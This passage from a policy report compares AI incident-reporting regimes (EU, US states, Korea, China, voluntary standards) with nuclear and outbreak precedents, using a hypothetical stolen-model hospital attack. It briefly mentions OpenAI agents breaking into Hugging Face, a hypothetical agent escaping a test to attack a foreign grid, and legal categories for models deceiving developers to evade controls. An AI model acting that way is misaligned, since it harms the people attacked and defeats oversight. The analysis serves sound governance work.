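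They also suggest secure systems for showing outside authorities the internal uses that meet a legal threshold. This could give other countries their earliest warning, before a model is released, but companies and governments have the most reason to keep this information secret.

For incident response, the contributors want faster patching, worldwide DNA screening and shared reporting of serious cyber incidents that involve AI. They compare shared reporting to the way competing aircraft manufacturers pool accident data. The comparison is encouraging, but rivals could use cyber incident data to attack each other, a risk aircraft manufacturers don't usually face when they share accident data.

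The agenda doesn't commit anyone to funding the research, and the contributors didn't all agree on how to rank the priorities. They also concede that a lack of research may not be the main obstacle, since researchers had predicted some of the past year's prominent incidents and knew how to prevent them. Support from several expert reports may overstate how much agreement there is, because Yoshua Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, co-chairs the UN panel and sat on the steering committee in Singapore.

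### Nuclear accidents

States have already tried to make each other report dangerous accidents. On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, and the Soviet government told nobody abroad. Two days later, staff at a Swedish power station about 1,100 kilometres away found radioactive material on a worker's shoes. The Soviet government announced the accident that evening, after Swedish diplomats asked about it. Soviet officials were used to secrecy and feared panic and embarrassment, and the plant's managers had understated the radiation in their first reports.

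Five months later, states adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. It applies when an accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that could cross a border and affect another country's safety. The country responsible must notify the states at risk and the International Atomic Energy Agency "forthwith", but the convention sets no specific deadline. Each member needs a contact point that is always available. Reporting an accident with a nuclear weapon is voluntary.

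Few accidents have met this trigger, so there are few cases from which to judge compliance. Japan informed the Agency about the Fukushima accident on the day it began in March 2011, but South Korea complained weeks later that it was not warned before the plant's operator released contaminated water into the sea. In 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium. Masson, Steinhauser and colleagues (2019) traced it to the southern Urals in Russia, but Russia denied responsibility and no country has reported an accident. The levels in other countries were harmless, so even a government that knew the source could have argued that it had no duty to report it.

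The permanent contact points would suit AI well. The trigger for reporting would be harder to adapt, because a reactor has a known location and a government that licenses it. An attacker in one country might run a second country's open-weight model on computers in a third, and each government could say that another should report. AI incidents also have no equivalent of fallout, which other countries can detect. An AI agent that breaks into a foreign network may leave traces only in the victim's own logs.

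### Outbreaks of disease

The International Health Regulations, which bind 196 countries, have a more flexible trigger. A government that learns of an urgent health event has 48 hours to assess it, using four questions:

1. Is the impact on public health serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
4. Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

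If the answer to any two is yes, the government must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours. A few diseases, such as smallpox, are always reportable. The WHO can also act on unofficial reports and ask a government to verify them, and the government then has 24 hours to reply.

Compliance has been mixed. On 31 December 2019, WHO staff noticed a public statement about pneumonia cases in Wuhan. They asked China for information the next day and got a reply on 3 January. Chinese laboratories had sequenced the new virus by about 5 January, but the genome became public only on 11 January, when a team in Shanghai released it without official permission.

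Some delays have nothing to do with secrecy. Guinea's Ebola outbreak began in December 2013, but nobody identified the disease until March 2014, partly because doctors there had never seen it and local laboratories couldn't test for it. Governments that do know about an outbreak may fear that reporting it will lead to travel bans, as happened to South Africa after it reported Omicron.

The WHO can't fine a country that reports late, so much depends on whether reporting is in the country's own interest. Suppose restrictions would cost it *R*, and that if it stays silent there is a probability *p* that others find out, in which case it pays *R* plus a further cost *P* in lost trust. If *C* is any compensation for reporting, the country gains by reporting when:

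**R − C < p × (R + P)**

With *R* = $100 million, *P* = $20 million, *p* = 70% and no compensation, reporting costs $100 million and silence costs $84 million on average, so the country stays silent. Compensation of $20 million would change its decision by lowering the cost of reporting to $80 million. Better outside detection that raised *p* to 90% would also change its decision, because silence would then cost $108 million on average. These figures are illustrative and leave out the medical help that a country may get by reporting.

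The four questions would be useful for AI. OpenAI's agents did little damage at Hugging Face, but the break-in was unusual, and its effects could have spread abroad because developers around the world use Hugging Face's models and data. The answer to two of the questions is therefore yes, so an international rule of this kind would have covered the incident, which fell below California's threshold.

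Criminals can learn how to repeat an attack from a detailed report of an AI incident, a risk that outbreak reports usually don't carry. Governments could therefore report in two stages, as software suppliers often do with security flaws. The first message would list what other countries should disconnect, and the technical details would follow once a fix was available. AI agents can cross borders in seconds, so taking 48 hours to assess an incident before sending the first message would be too slow.

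### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have agreed on a channel for AI incidents, but they have published very little about how it will work. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that the two countries agreed in May to start new talks on AI safety. In September, negotiators discussed a notification system for incidents that threaten national security, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026).

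Both governments announced the channel after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington later that month. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. The official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) are almost identical, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". Neither quoted passage defines an incident.

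US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the United States and China also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. But President Trump had said he was reluctant to add new guardrails, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

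Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), they agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. The agreement covers each side's own conduct but doesn't settle how either would warn the other about an accident. They are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

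A communication channel between governments could matter most in the first hour of an incident. If an AI agent escaped from a test in California and broke into a Chinese electricity company, Beijing might take this for an American attack and retaliate. Washington could use the channel to explain that the agent was not acting on anyone's orders and how to recognise and stop it. But a government that had attacked deliberately could send the same message, so Beijing would need evidence it could check, such as logs from the test.

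A hotline also needs people at both ends who will answer. China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart in February 2023, just after the United States had shot down a Chinese balloon. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues for regular contact before an emergency. The Washington–Moscow hotline, set up in 1963, is a useful model because operators at both ends send test messages every hour. Washington and Beijing could also start by contacting each other about minor incidents, which would show whether messages reach the right people while little is at stake.

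### Countries with few defenders

A criminal with an open-weight model can attack a hospital in Malawi as easily as one in Munich. The hospital in Malawi probably has fewer specialists and older equipment, and its suppliers may not be among the trusted defenders who get early access to new models from developers. The exposure formula, 2^(−T/h), shows what different kinds of help might achieve, though all the figures are illustrative.

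| Situation | Time for repairs (*T*) | Time to fix half (*h*) | Still exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich country | 6 months | 2 months | 12.5% |
| Poor country without help | 1 month | 6 months | 89% |
| Poor country with early access only | 6 months | 6 months | 50% |
| Poor country with repair teams only | 1 month | 2 months | 71% |
| Poor country with both | 6 months | 2 months | 12.5% |

Even if a developer gives a country free access to its best defensive model, the country still needs people who can install the fixes and money to replace machines that are too old to fix.

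Countries often receive help only after an attack has done its damage. In 2022, ransomware attacks disrupted Costa Rica's tax and customs systems and later its public health service, and the president declared a national emergency. The United States and Spain were among the countries that helped, and the United States later promised $25 million to strengthen Costa Rica's cybersecurity. Costa Rica is a middle-income country with wealthy partners. A poorer country hit at the same time as twenty others might have to wait much longer, so it would be better off agreeing in advance with other countries on who will help and who will pay.

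International rules work poorly when they impose duties without funding them. The International Health Regulations require every country to be able to detect and respond to outbreaks, but by 2014 only 64 had told the WHO that they met the standard. A treaty that required every state to report AI incidents within a day would probably meet with similarly poor compliance unless it also paid for people to find the incidents.

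Poorer countries can offer evidence of attacks in return. In 2007, Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples with the WHO because foreign companies could use them to make vaccines that Indonesians couldn't afford. Four years later, WHO members agreed on a framework that links sharing flu viruses to receiving some of any pandemic vaccine. An AI agreement could similarly give countries early access to defensive models and repair teams if they promptly share evidence of attacks. This would also benefit richer countries, since attackers may try a new method first where they expect weak defences.

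### Regional or global arrangements

Neighbouring countries often share power lines, languages and laws, and a small group can usually agree faster than the whole UN can. In response to Chernobyl, for example, the EU adopted a rule in 1987 that a member state must alert the others when it decides to take widespread measures to protect its own people from radiation. That trigger is easier to check than the one in the global convention, because nobody has to judge whether a release might matter abroad.

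Regional bodies can also pool scarce specialists. In early February 2020, only two African countries could test for Covid-19. The Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention and the WHO supplied tests and trained laboratory staff, and about two months later more than 40 countries could test for the virus. Few small states could afford a full-time team for AI incidents, but ten of them might be able to share one.

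The main weakness of regional arrangements is that attackers and AI models don't stay in one region. A perfect European system for screening DNA orders would do nothing about a supplier in Asia that sells to a laboratory in South America without screening the order. Most leading developers are in the United States or China, so a regional group elsewhere might learn of a dangerous model only when everyone else did. Neighbouring countries also tend to suffer the same blackout or outbreak at once, so none has people to spare to help the others. Rich regions would build much stronger systems than poor ones. The G7's reporting framework for AI developers and ASEAN's guide to AI governance, for example, come from groups with very different resources.

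Warnings also need a common hub. If each of the UN's 193 members kept a separate channel to every other member, they would need 18,528 channels, compared with 193 to a central body. A global body would suit brief warnings and minimum rules for suppliers, where one missing country can undo the work of the others. Regional teams could handle repairs, exercises and emergency help. These teams could start work before there is a global treaty, provided they use the same format for incident reports, so that a team in Seoul can understand a warning from Nairobi without anyone rewriting it.

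## Comparing governance frameworks

A common format for incident reports is of little use unless somebody has to send one. Whether anybody does depends on the governance framework, meaning the law, code, standard or company policy that sets out how to manage AI risks. These documents often have similar titles but very different effects. A planner can compare them by answering eight questions about each:

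1. Whom does it cover?
2. Do they have to comply?
3. Which risks does it address?
4. Which of the four functions (resist, absorb, recover and adapt) does it serve?
5. Which levels does it give duties to?
6. How fast must someone report an incident, and to whom?
7. Who checks?
8. What is the penalty for breaking the rules?

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Its strictest rules for such models cover those it classifies as having systemic risk, which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers of these models must test them, reduce severe risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents.

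The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) turns these duties into detailed commitments for developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI). Its safety chapter focuses on CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Developers normally have to report a model's risks to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, by the time they release the model. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that a company can decline to sign the Code and show in another way that it complies with the Act. Meta declined in 2025, but the Act still applies to it.

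The Code's deadline for a first incident report depends on the harm. It runs from the day the developer learns that its model was involved:

- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for other serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights

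The developer must report even if it only has good reason to suspect that its model was the cause. It then sends an update at least every four weeks, and a final report analyzing the causes within 60 days of the incident's end. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission doesn't treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, though it is too early to tell whether this will hold in practice.

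Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, test models and order changes. It can also fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that, in the most extreme case, the Commission can take a model off the market.

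The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Commission has also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026). Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents this questioning as the first test of the rules. The staff is small for such strong powers, since the unit that evaluates models had 36 people when the powers took effect, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

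Another part of the Act covers high-risk uses of AI, such as deciding which emergency patients to treat first. It would give hospitals and their suppliers more duties than the rules on models do. But the EU has postponed most of these rules to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports.

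### Three American states

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has applied since January 2026. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the incident-reporting rules in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) take effect on 1 January 2027.

All three laws cover models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and follow it, although in Illinois this duty starts only in 2028. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new model and send the state a summary, normally every three months, of the risks from using their models internally. These internal-use summaries could give a state some warning about a model before its release.

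The laws focus on catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a CBRN weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

Developers have to report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

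- theft of a model's weights, or tampering with them, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

Only the last can be reportable before anybody has suffered harm.

California gives developers 15 days after they discover an incident to report it to its Office of Emergency Services. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours from when the developer has good reason to believe an incident has occurred. This is stricter both because the deadline is shorter and because a company can't delay it by investigating until it is certain. New York's reports go to an office in its Department of Financial Services, and Illinois's go to both its emergency agency and its attorney general. If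 an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states require the developer to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) scored SB 53 against ten principles of AI governance and found that the law matched them only partly or vaguely. It also questions whether disclosure is enough to address catastrophic risk. Disclosure has some force because California can penalise a company that breaks its own published framework. But the company writes that framework, so it has a reason to promise little.

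From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer or be paid according to the result. But the audit covers whether the developer complied with the law and its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass.

### South Korea and China

South Korea's framework act on AI took effect on 22 January 2026. It covers companies that develop AI or build products or services on it. Developers of the largest models must assess and reduce risks, set up a system for responding to safety incidents and send the results to the science ministry. Companies that offer "high-impact" AI, for example in healthcare or energy, need a risk management plan and human supervision. The act sets no general deadline for reporting an incident. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the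 government said it would impose no fines for at least the first year.

China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, published by a national standards committee in September 2025, is voluntary guidance with no penalties of its own. It covers a wider range of risks than the American laws, from faults in models to loss of control and effects on employment. It addresses developers, service providers and users, and it recommends sharing threat information and preparing for emergencies. The first version, from 2024, also advised users in key sectors to be able to switch quickly to human staff or older methods after an accident, as a hospital would need to do.

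### Voluntary frameworks

The G7's Hiroshima reporting framework, which the OECD runs, is a questionnaire in which companies describe how they identify risks, secure their models and handle incidents. The OECD publishes the answers without checking them. About 20 organisations took part in the first round in 2025. A hospital choosing an AI supplier could compare the answers, but the questionnaire isn't a way to send urgent warnings.

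Two other frameworks help organisations manage their own AI. The US standards agency, NIST, published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. It divides the work into governing, mapping, measuring and managing risks, and a 2024 supplement for generative AI adds more than 200 suggested actions. ISO 42001, an international standard also published in 2023, sets requirements for an organisation's system for managing AI and includes 38 controls. An accredited body can certify that an organisation meets the standard. Certificates usually last three years, with a smaller audit every year.

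In *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, Dhiman (2026) warns against treating these frameworks and the EU AI Act as interchangeable. The Act regulates AI and the companies that supply or use it, while ISO 42001 covers how an organisation is run, so an ISO 42001 certificate doesn't prove that a product is legal. Dhiman also finds a growing gap between all three and general-purpose AI, especially agents.

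Voluntary standards can gain legal force. Colorado's original AI law let companies use the NIST framework or ISO 42001 as part of a defence in court, but the state repealed and replaced that law in 2026. The ASEAN guide, written for companies in Southeast Asia that develop or use AI, is also voluntary and has no incident deadlines or penalties.

### The frameworks side by side

This table shows the position in December 2026. The entries for functions are judgements about where most of each framework's content lies.

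| Framework | Who is covered | Binding? | Main risks | Functions | Levels with duties | First incident report | Who checks | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (general-purpose models) and Code | Model developers | Act yes, Code optional | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, manipulation | Resist, adapt | Organisations, EU and national authorities | 2–15 days, to the AI Office | AI Office | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
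| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | Yes | Catastrophes | Resist, some adapt | Organisations, state agencies | 15 days, to the Office of Emergency Services | Attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers | From January 2027 | Catastrophes | Resist, some adapt | Organisations, state agencies | 72 hours, to the Department of Financial Services | That department and the attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million |
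| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers | From January 2027, partly 2028 | Catastrophes | Resist, some adapt | Organisations, state agencies | 72 hours, to the emergency agency and attorney general | Both, plus auditors from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million |
| South Korea's framework act | Developers and companies offering AI services | Yes | Safety, rights, deception | Resist, some absorb | Organisations, government | No general deadline | Science ministry | 30 million won |
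| China's Framework 2.0 | Developers, providers, users | No | Technical faults, misuse, social effects | Resist, some absorb and adapt | All four, as advice | None | Nobody | None |
| G7 Hiroshima reporting | Companies that volunteer | No | Risks of advanced AI | Resist | Organisations | None | Nobody | None |
| NIST framework | Any organisation | No | Any AI risk | All four, within one organisation | Organisations | None | The organisation itself | None |
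| ISO 42001 | Any organisation | No | Any AI risk | Resist, adapt | Organisations | Set by the organisation | Certifying body | Loss of certificate |

The penalties differ most. For a developer with worldwide sales of $30 billion a year, the EU's maximum fine of 3% would be $900 million, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation. Bad publicity or a lawsuit could cost the company far more than California's fine, but those costs may also tempt it to keep quiet. If reporting late saved the company $20 million in lost sales, even a certain $1 million penalty wouldn't deter it.

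A large maximum fine will not deter companies if the regulator never uses it. The European Commission says it will turn first to technical discussions with developers. That is sensible while the rules are new, because companies may share more in a discussion than in a dispute, but it will make it hard for outsiders to tell whether the AI Office is getting results.

New York and Illinois charge large developers for the cost of administering their AI laws. A larger levy of this kind could pay for resilience, but the current charges go to the regulator rather than to hospitals.

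### A stolen model and a hospital

A hypothetical incident shows how the frameworks differ in practice. On Monday 1 February 2027, a large American developer discovers that an intruder has copied the weights of its best model. The developer offers the model in the EU, California, New York and Illinois, and has signed the EU Code. The intruder strips out the safeguards and, on 11 February, uses the model to break into a hospital's network and encrypt its records. The hospital turns ambulances away for four days, then recovers from its backups. On 15 February, investigators tell the developer that the attacker used its model.

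Suppose first that the hospital is in the EU. The theft alone is reportable, so the developer has to tell the AI Office by 6 February, five days before the attack. After 15 February, it also has to report the attack, and the deadline is 17 February if the disruption was "serious and irreversible". The developer could argue that a hospital that recovered in four days suffered nothing irreversible, in which case the five-day deadline for cyberattacks gives it until 20 February. The Code also requires a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution. It is unclear when that would be, because nobody can recall a stolen model.

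If the hospital is in California, SB 53 doesn't require the developer to report the theft on discovering it, because nobody has died or been injured. The attack isn't reportable either if no patient is harmed. Damage of more than $1 billion might not change this, since a person directed the attack and the law's cyberattack category covers only attacks without meaningful human oversight.

Suppose a patient died because the ambulance had to drive further, and the developer learned of this on 15 February. The theft has arguably resulted in a death, so the developer has until 2 March to tell the Office of Emergency Services. Its lawyers might still argue that the longer journey, or the hospital's poor security, was the real cause.

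New York defines the incident in the same words, so the developer does not have to report anything until someone is hurt. It then has 72 hours to report the incident, until 18 February.

| Event | EU | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft, nobody hurt | AI Office by 6 February | No report | No report |
| Hospital attack, nobody hurt | AI Office by 17 or 20 February | Probably no report | Probably no report |
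| A patient dies | Same reports, with the death included | Office of Emergency Services by 2 March | Department of Financial Services by 18 February |
| Warning owed to the hospital under AI law | None | None | None |
| Compensation owed to the hospital under AI law | None | None | None |

The 24-hour rule for imminent danger doesn't fill this gap in either state. It applies to critical safety incidents, and a theft counts as one only if it results in death or injury. A responsible developer would probably warn the police voluntarily.

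The report of the theft is the most useful because it comes while hospitals still have time to prepare. The states' narrower definition saves officials from reading about minor breaches, but thefts of a frontier model's weights should be rare enough to report every time. The states could gain a lot by simply removing the words about death and injury from that part of the definition.

Even in the EU, an early report helps the hospital only if somebody passes on the warning. The Code requires the developer's first report to include any action it recommends to the authorities, which could include disconnecting certain systems. But the Code covers what developers tell the AI Office and doesn't require anybody to warn hospitals. The American laws keep reports out of public records but let state agencies share them with other parts of government.

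In the EU, the hospital can instead turn for help to NIS2, a directive on cybersecurity for essential services. A hospital covered by NIS2 must send an early warning within 24 hours of discovering a serious incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report about a month later. The national incident response team should reply within 24 hours where possible, and must give technical support if the hospital asks for it.

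New York and California require hospitals themselves to report certain incidents, but neither state's rule requires the AI developer to help. New York hospitals have 72 hours to tell the state health department about a serious cyber incident. California hospitals have 15 business days to tell the state health department and the patient if someone has unlawfully seen a patient's medical records.

Compensation is uncertain everywhere. The RAISE Act gives victims no right to sue over violations, and in California only the attorney general can recover the penalty. The hospital could still sue for negligence, but it would have to show that the developer's poor security caused its loss, even though a criminal carried out the attack. New EU liability rules for products sold from 9 December 2026 cover defective software, including AI. Hospitals can't use these rules. Injured patients can, but they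 would have to argue that a model altered by a thief was a defective product.

### What AI law leaves to other law

The invented incident suggests that AI laws mainly bind developers and mainly serve resistance and reporting, while absorption and recovery depend on other law. The laws' texts largely support this. SB 53 lists ten topics that a developer's framework must cover, including capability thresholds, outside assessments and the security of model weights. Only one, "identifying and responding to critical safety incidents", is mainly about what to do after something has gone wrong. New York and Illinois use almost the same list. All three laws cover only the developer's response under this topic, so a developer's full compliance would not ensure that a hospital could run a ward using paper records.

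Incident reports also support adaptation, but slowly. From 1 January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual anonymised summary of the incidents it has reviewed. New York's first summary is due in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029. If the developer in the example reported a death in California in March 2027, other hospitals might first read about it ten months later, in a summary that doesn't name the model. The EU's final reports should contain more useful lessons because developers have to analyse the causes and describe any related near misses they have detected. However, the Code doesn't require developers to publish these reports.

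There are some exceptions. Korea's act covers companies that offer AI services in important sectors. The EU's high-risk rules will require systems to withstand errors and faults, and mention backup plans as one way to do this. The NIST framework goes furthest, recommending contingency plans for failures of AI from outside suppliers, ways to switch a system off, and procedures for recovering from incidents. A hospital could base most of its continuity plan for AI on these recommendations. So the hypothesis holds well for the binding rules now in force, but not for voluntary guidance.

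The binding duties to absorb shocks and recover from them come mostly from laws that aren't specific to AI. NIS2 requires essential services to keep backups and plan for disaster recovery and crisis management. American health privacy rules require hospitals to have backup, recovery and emergency operation plans for electronic patient records. In China, operators of critical infrastructure must report fairly serious cyber incidents within an hour, a far shorter deadline than any in the AI laws.

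DORA, the EU's law on the digital resilience of banks and other financial firms, is the most demanding of these frameworks and has applied since January 2025. A bank must keep a register of its technology suppliers, test its systems regularly and plan how it would leave a supplier that supports an important function. It must report a major incident within four hours of classifying it as major, and no more than 24 hours after learning of it. European authorities directly oversee the suppliers that matter most to the financial system. If a bank uses an outside AI model for an important function, these rules should make it consider how to manage without that model.

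Hospitals have no equivalent of DORA, although a supplier's failure can harm patients more than it harms bank customers. Extending DORA's main ideas to large hospitals would probably do more for recovery than adding another duty for developers. Small clinics couldn't afford the testing, so they would need a lighter version or a shared service paid for by the government.

Relying on other laws also leaves gaps. Lawmakers wrote these rules mainly for outages and break-ins. If an AI model starts sorting urgent referrals to the bottom of the list, no network has failed and no data has leaked, so it may be unclear whether anyone has to report it. NIS2 also exempts many small organisations. A hospital can have a recovery plan for its records without anyone checking whether staff can still do the AI's work by hand. None of these laws helps people who lose their jobs to AI, which is a matter for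 employment and benefits law.

A planner needs to read a country's AI law together with its cybersecurity, health, emergency, liability and employment law. A comparison based on AI acts alone would underrate a country with strong rules for hospitals and overrate one that only requires developers to publish documents.

### One binding regime or several

Supporters of a single binding regime can point to the paperwork in the hypothetical incident. If the patient died, the developer would have to send six initial reports to five authorities: two to the AI Office and one each to California, New York, the Illinois emergency agency and the Illinois attorney general. The same staff may be trying to find the thief at the time. One report to one body would be faster to write and harder to overlook.

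A single regime would also make incidents easier to compare. If three serious thefts happened in a year and three separate regimes each learned of one, each might treat its case as isolated. An authority that saw all three could notice if the thieves had used the same method.

Voluntary agreement hasn't produced such a regime. In *What Does AI Success Look Like?*, Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2026) studied 13 documents on AI from the EU, the UN and other international bodies. Most were guidelines or recommendations, and the only regulation was the EU AI Act. The Council of Europe opened a treaty on AI for signature in 2024, but no signatory had ratified it by March 2026. Golpayegani and colleagues recommend moving beyond general principles to more coordinated rules.

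The best argument for variety, which is also the argument for polycentric governance, is that one centre's mistake needn't spread to the others. If the whole world had adopted California's definition, nobody would have had to report the stolen model before the attack. Similarly, a single EU decision delayed the high-risk rules in all 27 member states. Separate regimes can also improve on each other. New York and Illinois adopted a 72-hour deadline instead of California's 15 days, and Illinois added audits.

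Countries may also have good reasons to want different rules. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that acceptable levels of risk may vary with a country's institutions, culture and politics. A country with few hospital beds might reasonably want earlier warnings than one with plenty.

Having several laws doesn't guarantee that they differ in substance. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as sharing the same core template. Each also copies the clause that makes a theft reportable only after a death or injury, so all three have the same gap and can fail for the same reason.

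Incident reports benefit from uniformity, so countries could agree on one form, one short deadline and a minimum definition of an incident that includes the theft of model weights. Safety standards, audits and duties for hospitals benefit more from countries trying different approaches, because nobody yet knows which work best.

Each of the American state laws already allows a developer to meet the state's reporting duty by following a federal rule that is at least as strict, once the state has approved that rule. New York would still require copies of the reports, and Illinois would accept only a federal rule that also required independent audits. Countries could recognise each other's reporting rules in the same way, so that one report would satisfy several governments. But they might recognise a weaker rule for the sake of good relations.
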